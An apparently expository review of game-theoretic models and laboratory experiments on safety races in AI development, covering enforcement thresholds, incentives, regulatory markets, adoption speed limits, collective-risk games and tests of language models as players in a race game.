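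In Li and colleagues' model, every free rider adds risk, and the first adds the most. The table shows how much risk each additional free rider adds to a group of six that does no protective work, if each one cuts the group's chance of escaping disaster by 30 per cent.

| Other members who are careless | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk added by one more | 30% | 21% | 15% | 10% | 7% | 5% |

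If being careful lowers a member's payoff by 0.12 on balance and a disaster lowers it by 1, being careful is the better choice as long as no more than two of the others are careless. As in a stag hunt, the group can stay safe with everyone careful, but it can also stay careless. The prize matters again here, because a member that expected to gain more than 0.18 by being the only careless one would cut corners even if it were certain that all five others would be careful.

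## Models of the rule itself

A rule deters careless work only if the expected penalty is larger than the expected gain. In the two-team race, a careless team gains a much better chance of winning the prize, so the most direct rule takes the prize away from a team caught being careless. The payoffs in Han and colleagues' model show how strong such a rule would have to be, although the model doesn't include one.

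### How strong the rule has to be

Let d be the probability that an authority strips an unsafe team of its prize. This number covers every step from detection to punishment. If inspectors catch 60 per cent of unsafe teams and courts uphold half of the penalties, d is 0.3. An unsafe team then keeps its prize only if it escapes both the setback and the authority, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − d). Putting this in place of 1 − p in the earlier conditions gives two thresholds:

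safe is the best reply to safe when d > 1 − 1/(2s(1 − p))
safe is risk-dominant when d > 1 − 1/(3s(1 − p))

At s = 1.5 and p = 0.5, in the middle of the dilemma zone, d has to be above 0.33 for the first and above 0.56 for the second. With five teams, the 3 in the second formula becomes 5 × H₅, or about 11.4, so d has to be above 0.88.

| Setback probability (p) | Safe is the best reply to safe, two teams | Safe is risk-dominant, two teams | Safe is risk-dominant, five teams |
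|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | no rule needed | 0.26 | 0.81 |

The rule has to be strongest when the risk to the teams themselves is lowest. At p = 0.1, the teams prefer both being unsafe to both being safe, so the only reason for a rule is harm to outsiders, and the rule alone has to make the teams act safely. A larger speed advantage also calls for a stronger rule. At p = 0.5, if cutting corners tripled a team's speed, the threshold for risk dominance with two teams would rise from 0.56 to 0.78.

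Mistakes by the authority weaken the rule. If the authority wrongly took the prize from one safe team in five, d would have to rise from 0.56 to 0.64, because safe teams could also lose everything.

Who gets the forfeited prize matters even more. The thresholds above assume that nobody does, as when a regulator bans a product. A safe team with an unsafe rival then still earns nothing, so if both teams already cut corners, neither has a reason to change for any d below 1. Suppose instead that the authority gave the prize to the other team if that team was safe or escaped punishment. At p = 0.5 and d = 0.4, a safe team facing an unsafe one would expect 40 per round from the prize, compared with 31.5 if it cut corners too. Against a safe rival, it would expect 50 if safe and 45 if unsafe. With the other settings unchanged, any d above 0.33 would make safety the better choice whatever the rival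 does.

The original model showed that taking away only the income from intermediate products has almost no effect in a short race. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) therefore studies incentives that change a team's speed.

### Slowing unsafe teams or speeding up safe ones

In this model, the teams themselves provide the incentives. A punisher always develops safely. If its rival was unsafe in the previous round, the punisher gives up some of its own speed to slow the rival down. It might report misconduct to the authorities or the press, or refuse to collaborate. A rewarder also develops safely, but it gives up some speed to help a safe rival go faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff.

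Han and colleagues find that punishment helps even if it slows both teams equally, so that the punisher can never overtake. By their formula, at s = 1.5, punishers become risk-dominant over unsafe teams above p = 0.72 if both teams lose 0.5 of speed, and above p = 0.60 if both lose 1. Without punishment, the threshold is 0.78. If both lose 1.5 or more, neither team ever finishes, and the threshold falls to 0.33, which eliminates the dilemma zone.

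Most of this improvement comes from counting payoffs per round. When both teams lose 1, the unsafe team still wins, but it takes 198 rounds instead of 67, so the same prize is worth much less per round. If teams cared only about winning and not about when, the line would be at 0.67 with or without punishment, unless the punishment stopped the race. A punisher that can stop its rival only by stopping itself may also be unwilling to carry out the threat.

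Punishment changes who wins when it slows the rival much more than the punisher. If the punisher slows itself by 0.3 to slow its rival by 1, it moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5. Punishers can then displace unsafe teams even in the innovation zone, and Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. At p = 0.25, two unsafe teams would earn 57.8 each per round and two safe teams 51 each, so the change to safe teams lowers earnings by about 12 per cent.

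Rewards work only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. The table shows the share of time simulated populations spent developing unsafely at p = 0.75, in the upper part of the dilemma zone.

| Speed the giver loses | Speed the other team loses or gains | Unsafe with punishers present | Unsafe with rewarders present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 34% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 26% | 16% |

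In the second row, two rewarders who help each other move at 2.5, faster than any unsafe team, so helping removes the advantage of acting unsafely. When players imitated success more strongly, the gap widened, with 72 per cent unsafe behaviour with punishers and none with rewarders.

In the simulations, rewarders displace unsafe teams, but ordinary safe teams then displace the rewarders, because a safe team that accepts help without giving any earns more. Rewarders almost disappear as a result. If a government paid for the help, the help would not depend on rewarders surviving.

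Rewards did not reduce risk-taking at p = 0.25, where the teams preferred to take risks. Han and colleagues therefore think rewards are the safer choice when the level of risk is unknown, and that strong sanctions suit technologies known early on to be dangerous, such as new aircraft and medical products. But if accidents at p = 0.25 would harm outsiders, it is a drawback that rewards don't reduce risk-taking.

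### Promises that bind only those who make them

A government could also let teams choose whether to be subject to punishment. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two teams can agree beforehand to be safe in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. If a team signs and then cuts corners, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A team that refuses to sign can cut corners without being punished.

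The simulations used s = 1.5. At low risk, most teams refused to sign and developed unsafely. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, most signed, kept their promise and punished partners who broke it. At higher risk, most developed safely without signing. Han and colleagues call this an escape from over-regulation, because teams take risks when doing so benefits them as a group and develop safely when it does not, without a regulator having to know which case applies.

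The agreement works because signers do not stay safe when their rival refuses, so either both teams are safe or both are unsafe. If we ignore the small cost of making an agreement, a team gains by signing with a willing partner exactly where the teams jointly prefer safety, above the line at p = 0.33. A team that refuses can no longer take the whole prize from a safe rival, and a willing team loses nothing by offering to sign.

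A team that signs and then cheats is a bigger problem. If punishment slows the cheat a lot and the punisher only a little, the cheat falls behind and loses. If it slows both equally, Han and colleagues find that some cheats may persist. Punishing also has a free-rider problem. As long as nobody cheats, signers who would never punish earn as much as those who would, so they can become common without anyone noticing. A cheat that meets one of them takes the whole prize. An outside institution avoids this problem because no team has to give up speed to punish another. Simulations with an institution gave similar results.

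A voluntary agreement needs more outside enforcement than its name suggests. At p = 0.5, a team that cheats and goes unpunished can expect 75 per round from the prize, compared with 50 if it keeps its promise. If the penalty for cheating is the loss of the prize, d again has to be above 0.33 for keeping the promise to be the best reply, and above 0.56 for it to be risk-dominant. The agreement changes who is subject to the rule, but the rule must be just as strong. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could secure compliance. Those contracts would rely on courts, so in practice the agreement would be an external rule that teams choose to accept.

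Han and colleagues model only pairs of teams, though they expect the same broad results in larger groups. With five teams, the same line applies if all five must sign. But if only four sign and stay safe, the fifth can take the whole prize. At p = 0.5, that is worth 75 per round to the fifth team, compared with 20 for joining the others. The four would be foolish to bind themselves without the fifth, so any one team can block the agreement. A state could bind the fifth team too, if that team operates within the state's reach.

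Nor do voluntary agreements protect outsiders, because the teams sign only where safety suits them jointly.

### Regulators with interests of their own

All these thresholds depend on inspection, which is expensive and easy to neglect. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this problem in a regulatory market, an arrangement proposed by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield. The government sets safety targets, and companies must hire a licensed private regulator to show that they meet them. Competition among regulators is supposed to produce better and cheaper inspection methods.

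In the model, a regulator can invest in good inspection, which costs 1 and catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, or save the money and catch nobody. Companies see their regulator's choice before deciding whether to develop safely. An unsafe company that gets caught must slow to half the speed of safe development. In the dilemma zone, this threat makes companies develop safely, but only if their regulator has invested in good inspection.

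Paying regulators for each unsafe company they catch gives them no incentive to regulate well. A good regulator deters its companies, catches nobody and loses the 1 it invested, while a lax regulator also catches nobody but spends nothing. In the simulations, regulators stopped investing and companies behaved as if there were no regulation. Such bounties also tempt regulators to invent or exaggerate violations.

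Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator in advance and taking the money back from any that misses an unsafe company, a scheme they call vigilant incentives. With a payment of 1.2, a good regulator whose companies are safe keeps 0.2 after its costs, and a lax one ends with 0. Many regulators in the dilemma zone then invested in good inspection, although some still became complacent after a long period of safety.

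This works only if the government discovers what the regulators missed. If it finds only half of the failures, a lax regulator keeps the payment half the time, and the payment must exceed 2 instead of 1 to make good inspection worthwhile. So the government still needs experts who can examine new AI systems independently. Bova and colleagues accept this and describe the market as a complement to government regulation. They also list collusion and capture among the dangers, and expect companies to pay more to a regulator they think will judge them favourably.

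The model also includes a regulator run directly by the government, with the same detection rate. This regulator ended unsafe development throughout the dilemma zone, which the private market did not, but it also slowed companies in the innovation zone. Private regulators mostly stopped investing there, because companies cut corners even under good inspection and a regulator that failed to catch them lost its payment. Bova and colleagues count this as an advantage of the market, since inspection declines where the companies are better off taking risks.

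That is an advantage only if the companies bear most of the harm. Bova and colleagues find that over-regulation is no longer an important concern once outsiders have enough to lose, and that larger payments to regulators are then justified. Given their payoffs, the payment would have to exceed about 2.8 to keep a good regulator at work when its companies are unsafe whatever it does.

In one example, they imagine large language models with a disaster risk of around 50 per cent and a speed advantage of around 4, and conclude that regulatory markets would mainly bring over-regulation. In that case, the companies jointly prefer safety only when the risk is above 75 per cent. But if each failure did outsiders harm worth more than twice a safe company's payoff, society would prefer safety even at 50 per cent.

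### Users who watch the regulator

Customers might push regulators to enforce the rules by refusing to buy products that a lax regulator has approved. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea in a model with separate populations of users, AI companies and regulators, where members of each population imitate its most successful members. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, companies decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. Regulators receive funding only when users adopt the system.

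In the basic version of the model, regulators pay for enforcement and gain nothing from it, so lax regulators always earn more. Heavier fines on companies do not help, because no regulator imposes them. Users still adopt unsafe AI if it benefits them somewhat. If it harms them, they adopt no AI and the market never develops.

Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe companies can lead to a cycle when users benefit even from unsafe AI. Regulators start enforcing, so companies become safe. With nobody left to catch, regulators stop enforcing, and companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues find the same weakness in bounties. In simulations where unsafe AI harms users, rewards alone never produced any trust.

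The outcome changes if users can see each regulator's record and adopt only when it is good, because a lax regulator then loses its funding. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, regulators gain by enforcing if more than an eighth of users adopt on this condition, even if there are no violators to catch. The simulated populations then reached trust, enforcement and safety together. The arrangement failed when enforcement cost 5, which was more than the funding. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build up their own capacity to assess AI systems, subsidise promising evaluators and publish information about which regulators are reliable.

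Too much trust can undo this arrangement. *Trust or Check?* (2026) treats trust as choosing to check less often, and finds that if users stop checking altogether, AI companies can shift growing risks onto them. It concludes that cheaper monitoring matters, and that users should never trust a system or its makers completely.

Users can discipline a regulator only if its failures harm them and they know it. They have less reason to punish a lax regulator for harm to strangers, and a bystander hurt by an AI system that someone else uses can't respond by refusing to buy it. Alalawi and colleagues also say that their model does not fully capture the race between companies, so it cannot show whether users' caution would outweigh a prize as large as the one in the two-team race. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* lists as open questions when users' adoption decisions slow a risky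 race and how public scandals change developers' incentives.

### Acting before the risk is known

A regulator has to set the strength of a rule before it knows p and s. Early in a technology's life, there is little evidence about its dangers. By the time there is enough, people depend on the technology and companies have built businesses around it, so it is much harder to change. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Bova et al. and Han et al. cite it as a reason to prefer rules that do less damage when the regulator is wrong.

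Suppose that s = 1.5 and a regulator thinks p is either 0.1 or 0.6. In both cases, the teams will be unsafe unless there is an effective rule. The table compares the two possible mistakes by the loss per team, as a multiple of what a safe team earns. It leaves out the cost of running the rule.

| Harm to outsiders from each failure | Cost of a needless rule (p = 0.1) | Cost of a missing rule (p = 0.6) | The rule is worthwhile if the chance that p is 0.6 exceeds |
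|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1.60 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.20 | 2% |

If only the teams can be hurt, the mistakes are about equally bad, and the regulator should act on whichever level of risk seems more likely. If outsiders stand to lose three times what a safe team earns, a 2 per cent chance of the higher level is enough to justify the rule.

These figures are calculated as if both mistakes were equally easy to correct. A government can repeal a needless rule, but some disasters can't be undone, which strengthens the case for acting early. However, rules can outlast their purpose. Han and colleagues mention the concern that heavy regulation makes it harder for small start-ups to compete and leaves a few big companies in control. Those companies would then have a reason to defend the rule. A needless rule would also do more harm if outsiders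 benefit from speed.

### Expanding only as fast as the evidence allows

A regulator can limit how widely a technology is used and change that limit over time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to be harmful. Each sector can use the old technology or the new one. If a disaster reveals that the new technology is harmful, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the more confident everyone becomes that there will not be one.

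A sector should adopt the new technology when

gain in output now > μλη × (value of what it would lose if it were locked in).

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is dangerous, and η is the probability that the sector could not go back.

Suppose, for example, that the new technology produces 20 per cent more than the old one, that λ is 10 per cent a year and η is 50 per cent, and that people discount the future at 5 per cent a year. Suppose also that the old technology improves by 1 per cent a year and the new one by 3 per cent. If μ is above 16 per cent, no sector should adopt the new technology, assuming that the damage after a disaster would be at least as large as the output. If μ is 10 per cent, the technology is worth using in sectors where the damage would be less than 1.25 times the output. If μ is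 5 per cent, that limit rises to 1.92 times. Without a disaster, μ falls from 10 to 5 per cent in about seven and a half years. On the best path, adoption therefore starts in the least dangerous sectors and usually speeds up only once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

Faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly. If the new technology in this example improved by 4 per cent a year instead of 3, the limit at μ = 10 per cent would fall from 1.25 to 1.13. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when misused, so faster progress also makes the potential damage grow faster. Faster progress also makes the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay matters less. Over short periods, it can instead be a reason to adopt faster, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner.

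Companies adopt a technology too fast if they bear only part of the damage it causes, and they may start in the wrong sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman cite AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Setting a separate tax for each sector can correct both problems, which a single tax for the whole economy generally cannot do. Where separate taxes are not feasible, they find it still helps to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

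The argument for waiting depends on how people learn about the technology's dangers. In this model, evidence arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, so waiting reduces output but doesn't slow learning. If some dangers show up only in use, a ban also delays their discovery. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. A company in its model learns as time passes and as it scales up, and it cannot scale back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares less about the harm or gains more from success.

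One recommended rule is a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the path it would choose, given its own information, if it controlled the technology directly, and revises it as evidence arrives. The company may go slower but not faster. If it goes as fast as the cap allows, the regulator gets the path it would have chosen anyway. If it goes slower, it has probably learned something worrying, and since it is keener on the technology than the regulator is, the regulator would want to slow down too. The regulator therefore does at least as well as it could by controlling the technology itself, whatever the company knows.

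Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy has a better worst-case guarantee than this one, and that it is the only policy with that guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. According to their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a regulator that uses taxes without a hard limit can face unlimited losses, because a company may keep finding just enough good news to continue when the regulator would have stopped.

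Their model has one company and no race. A rival would probably remove some of the benefit, because a company with bad news might press on to avoid falling behind. But in a race, a speed limit would also stop teams from gaining a lead by skipping precautions, which a single-company model cannot show. If both teams in Han and colleagues' race had to move at the speed of safe development, an unsafe team would save only the cost of precautions. With the simulation's settings and nobody checking for unsafe work, its expected payoff would be 52 × (1 − p) per round, compared with 51 for a safe team. A team would therefore do better by being safe whenever p was above 0.02, whatever its rival did. With five teams, the threshold would be 0.05.

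Under such a limit, inspectors would need to measure only how fast each team was moving, which may be easier than judging how careful it was. Like compulsory safety, the limit would still substantially reduce the teams' payoffs when risk is low. It would also need a strong penalty, because a team that secretly broke the limit could win the whole prize. With two teams and p = 0.5, the chance of losing that prize would again have to be above 0.56 to make compliance risk-dominant.

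## Laboratory experiments with people and with language models

Several of the models above imply that people become careful once the danger is great enough. In the two-team race, imitators come to develop safely when the probability of a setback is high, and in the collective-risk dilemma, contributions can sustain themselves once the risk passes a threshold. Experimenters have paid volunteers to play both kinds of game. In the collective-risk game, a higher risk made groups more likely to reach their shared target. But when people raced for a prize, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not detectably change how often they cut corners.

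### Reaching a shared target

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, every member put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, knowing what the others had given in the round before. If the account reached €120 by the end, members kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the condition.

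A member who contributed a fair share of the target, €20, kept €20. The table compares this with what members could expect to keep if nobody contributed.

| Risk if the group misses the target | Left after paying a fair share | Expected if nobody contributes | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |

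Missing the target made sense for the groups at 10 per cent, because gambling left them better off on average. At 50 per cent, they gained nothing on average by paying. Reaching the target was clearly worthwhile only at 90 per cent, and half the groups still missed it then.

According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, contributions rose when the risk was high, but most groups missed the target by a small margin. When the risk was 90 per cent, a member who had paid €18 could expect to keep only €2.20 after such a near miss, less than if nobody had paid anything.

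Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, ran a similar game with 240 students, with the risk fixed at 50 per cent. A computer made everyone's choices in the first three rounds, and every group had €36 in its account when the students took over. In half of the groups, members could make non-binding pledges about what they would give, once before the fourth round and once after the seventh.

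| Groups that reached the target | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal members | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal members | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Half of the equal groups succeeded without pledges, compared with one in ten at the same risk in the game of Milinski and colleagues. The compulsory start may explain the difference. By the fourth round, each member had paid €6 and had €34 left. Paying another €14 to reach the target would leave €20, while giving up would leave €17 on average, so contributing now paid better than gambling. The comparison is weak evidence because each experiment had only ten groups, but it fits the models in which cooperation is hard to start and easier to keep going. An authority that compelled the first few contributions might not need to compel the rest.

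In the unequal groups, the computer took €12 from each of three members (the poor) during the first three rounds and nothing from the other three (the rich). If everyone then paid an equal €14, the rich members would end with €26, compared with an expected €20 from giving up. The poor members would end with €14, the same as they could expect from giving up, so they could gain only if the rich paid more. In successful groups the rich did pay more, until rich and poor members had each paid about €20. In failing groups, the rich paid €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17.

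The difference was already visible in the first free round, when rich members gave €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the poor but only 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should contribute more. A single safety standard for a leading and a lagging company could cause the same dispute, because equal sacrifices may leave the weaker company with nothing to gain.

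Pledges seem to have helped most in unequal groups, although the evidence is thin. Six unequal groups succeeded with pledges and two without. If pledges made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would occur by chance about one time in twelve. Members mostly kept their pledges. After the second announcement, the unequal groups pledged an average of €32.60 for the last three rounds and paid €31.80.

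### When nobody knows how much is enough

Everyone in these games knew that €120 was enough, but in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), some groups did not know how much they needed to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each student ten chips worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each. Students could keep their chips or contribute them. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group, including the contributor. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost a large sum.

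In the simplest condition, the group needed 150 chips and the loss was €15 per member. In others, after everyone had contributed, a spinning wheel determined the loss (€10 to €20), the number of chips needed (100 to 200), or both. Before contributing, members proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

| Condition | Average pledge per member | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
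|---|---|---|---|
| Target and loss known | 14.7 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Loss uncertain | 14.4 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Target uncertain | 15.8 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 15.5 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the target ruined cooperation, while uncertainty about the size of the disaster did no harm. Bad luck with the wheel explains little of this, because sixteen of the twenty groups with an uncertain target contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the disaster, and the best of the other four had a one-in-five chance.

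The payoffs explain the collapse. If the target is known to be 150 and the other members each contribute 15 chips, a member who contributes none instead of 15 saves €6 but loses €15.75, because the group misses its target. With an uncertain target, once the group has 100 chips, each additional chip raises its chance of escaping the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each member. Every chip also pays each member €0.05, so a member who contributes an expensive chip spends €1 and gets back €0.20, though the group as a whole gains €2. Uncertainty therefore changes Barrett and Dannenberg's game from a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, as Pacheco and colleagues found in their model of uncertain thresholds.

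When the target was known, 98 per cent of members contributed at least what they had pledged. When the target was uncertain, 82 per cent contributed less than they had pledged, and when the loss was uncertain too, 75 per cent did. The two groups that failed when both the target and the loss were known each failed because one member broke a pledge.

Group members still contributed when the target was uncertain, although a purely selfish calculation would predict no contributions. The most common choice was ten chips, the number each member could contribute cheaply. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that even an uncertain threshold leads to more cooperation than no threshold.

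How much more uncertainty a group can tolerate seems to depend on how much it already faces. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg calculated a dividing line between small uncertainty, where groups should succeed, and large uncertainty, where they should fail. Behaviour in the laboratory changed sharply around that line. In a separate experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, uncertainty was most harmful when players also did not know the odds of the possible thresholds.

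Developers of a new technology are usually in that position, because nobody can tell them how much safety work is enough or even give them reliable odds. An authority cannot remove this uncertainty by announcing a number, but it can set a definite standard and punish companies that fall short, so that they face a known threshold and a known loss. This would restore the incentives of the groups that mostly succeeded, though the standard might still be too low to prevent the disaster.

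### Racing for a prize

In all these games, members who held back kept their own money but took nothing from the others. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds a prize that one player can win at another's expense. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the original two-team model, recruited people online and paired them at random. Each participant played a company that moved one step per round if it developed safely and one and a half steps if it did not.

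Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the points. Unsafe development also earned 1.4 points more than safe development in every round, whatever the rival did.

A player's risk of a setback was the maximum risk for that condition multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe. A setback destroyed all the player's earnings from the race, but only players who won or tied could suffer one. Both players could see their accumulated risk, their position and each other's last move.

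Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to make safer choices when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. Neither prediction came true. From the second round on, players made unsafe choices 55.8 per cent of the time at 60 per cent risk and 56.4 per cent of the time at 90 per cent.

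Of the 338 people analysed, 241 were in these two conditions, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. A rough calculation from the reported effect sizes suggests that the data are compatible with a true fall of up to about 6 percentage points. The two-team model with four strategies had predicted a fall from 98 per cent to 2 per cent.

Domingos and Han measured attitudes to risk by asking people to choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. These choices did not predict behaviour in the race. *Humans Are More Diverse*, which reanalysed the same data, found a correlation of −0.015 between the gamble chosen and the share of unsafe moves. Risk aversion did not predict contributions in Barrett and Dannenberg's game either. If these results hold outside the laboratory, it would be unwise to rely on cautious leaders to make a company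 safe.

After seeing the results, Domingos and Han added a third condition with a maximum risk of 10 per cent. Players in it acted unsafely 64 per cent of the time, about 8 percentage points more than in the other two conditions. This difference was statistically significant in simple comparisons. But 69 per cent of the players in the new condition came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent risk condition and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent risk condition. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer significant.

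Even if the difference is real, it does not occur where the model predicts. With strong imitation, nearly all of the predicted fall is between 60 and 90 per cent, where players showed none. Domingos and Han got a better match by making imitation very weak and experimentation common. At the strength they chose for imitation, a player who trails another by 10 points copies that player with a probability of about 52 per cent, close to a coin toss. The model can then fit the data, but mostly by allowing for a lot of noise.

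### What the players responded to

After the results refuted their registered predictions, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round on. The table gives results from their fullest exploratory regression and from the mixed model they had planned in advance, which lets each pair have its own baseline level of unsafe play. Positive numbers mean an unsafe choice was more likely. The p-values, which are unrelated to the setback probability p, give the chance of seeing an association at least this strong if none existed.

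| | Exploratory regression | Planned model |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe | 0.607 (p-value 0.002) | 0.282 (p-value 0.057) |
| Own last move was unsafe | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.620 (p-value below 0.001) |
| One step further ahead | −0.296 (p-value 0.048) | −0.286 (p-value 0.064) |
| First move was unsafe | 0.217 (p-value below 0.1) | not included |

A coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. This applies when the player's own last move was safe and the gap between the players was average. When the player's own last move was unsafe, the rival's move had a larger effect, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 73 per cent.

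Domingos and Han call the rival's last move the strongest predictor, but that depends on the statistical model. In the planned model, the rival's move matters about half as much, and its effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The player's own last move matters most in that model and has the opposite effect, as players tend to switch to safe after making an unsafe move.

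Because the matching was random, similar people are unlikely to have ended up together by selection, so players probably did influence one another. We cannot tell from the regressions whether they reacted to the last move or to everything before it, and Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as causes. In the reanalysis, the rival's last move carried almost half the weight in a statistical model of human choices, but that model scored only 54 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50.

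The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players were safe, a player one step ahead was less likely to turn unsafe. After a round in which the player had been unsafe, a lead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. When Domingos and Han estimated a single effect of position for all situations, it was small and, if anything, being ahead went with more unsafe play. Part of the reason may be that unsafe players move faster and so are more often ahead. Winners were unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

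People who fall behind could also act unsafely for a reason other than fear. A player too far behind to catch up cannot suffer a setback, so every unsafe round brings 1.4 extra points without risk. Real companies that fall behind can still have accidents, so this part of the behaviour may not carry over to them.

Domingos and Han list several other limits. The important patterns came from exploratory analysis, the races were short and simple, and the risk fell only on the person who took it. They also never varied the competition. Everyone had a rival and could win the prize, so the experiment cannot show how safely the same people would have acted without a race.

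### Why 90 per cent was a weak deterrent

A player faces the maximum risk only by being unsafe in every round. Suppose that two players have both been safe for eight rounds and the ninth turns out to be the last. If both stay safe, they share the prize and end with 59 points each. If only one of them is unsafe in that round, that player wins the whole prize and faces just a ninth of the maximum risk.

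| Maximum risk | Both safe throughout | One unsafe move in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 103.0 |
| 90% | 59 | 99.4 |

Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent reduces a gain of 44 points by less than 4. Players did not know which round would be the last, but an early unsafe move gives the same half-step lead, so always being safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once players can use conditional strategies. Removing the temptation in this example would require a guaranteed fine for each unsafe round of more than 40 points at the highest risk and more than 50 at the lowest.

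These figures do not fully explain why players were unsafe in more than half of their rounds. Two players who are always unsafe expect only 6.8 points each at a maximum of 90 per cent, so players also had a strong common interest in keeping unsafe moves rare.

### Language models as racers

Researchers have begun to use language models as stand-ins for human players, which makes it easier to repeat a game under many conditions. *Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the same race. In the basic version, each model played against a copy of itself. The table gives the share of unsafe choices for the five models with published results at each risk level. The figures for people exclude the first round.

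| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models took fewer risks as the danger rose, while the two OpenAI models showed no steady response. Claude Opus 5's choices looked the most calculated. It was unsafe in nearly every round when the danger was 10 per cent and in almost none when it was 90 per cent. Its average rate of unsafe choices over the first five rounds was 33 per cent, which implies that it was mostly safe at 60 per cent danger as well. This is close to what is best for the two players together, which is to choose safety when the danger is above about 13 per cent. Playing against a copy may make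 this easier, because each player is likely to do whatever the other does, and rival companies can't count on that.

GPT-5.4-nano's average over the first five rounds was almost the same as people's, 54 per cent compared with 56, but its behaviour differed. An algorithm that grouped races by their sequence of moves found eleven common patterns. People's races included all eleven, while almost all of Claude Opus 5's and Claude Sonnet 5's races fell into two, and more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's matched none. A sample of races played by one model therefore cannot replace a sample of races played by people.

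It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested understanding with 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that was not one of the seven that played.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Working out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current position | 37.0% |
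| Updating the position after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

A player that cannot tell who is ahead cannot be reacting to its position, and one that cannot calculate an expected payoff is not weighing the prize against the setback, even if its moves look sensible. Asking a model to explain the game would not have revealed these problems, because Qwen could repeat the rules almost perfectly.

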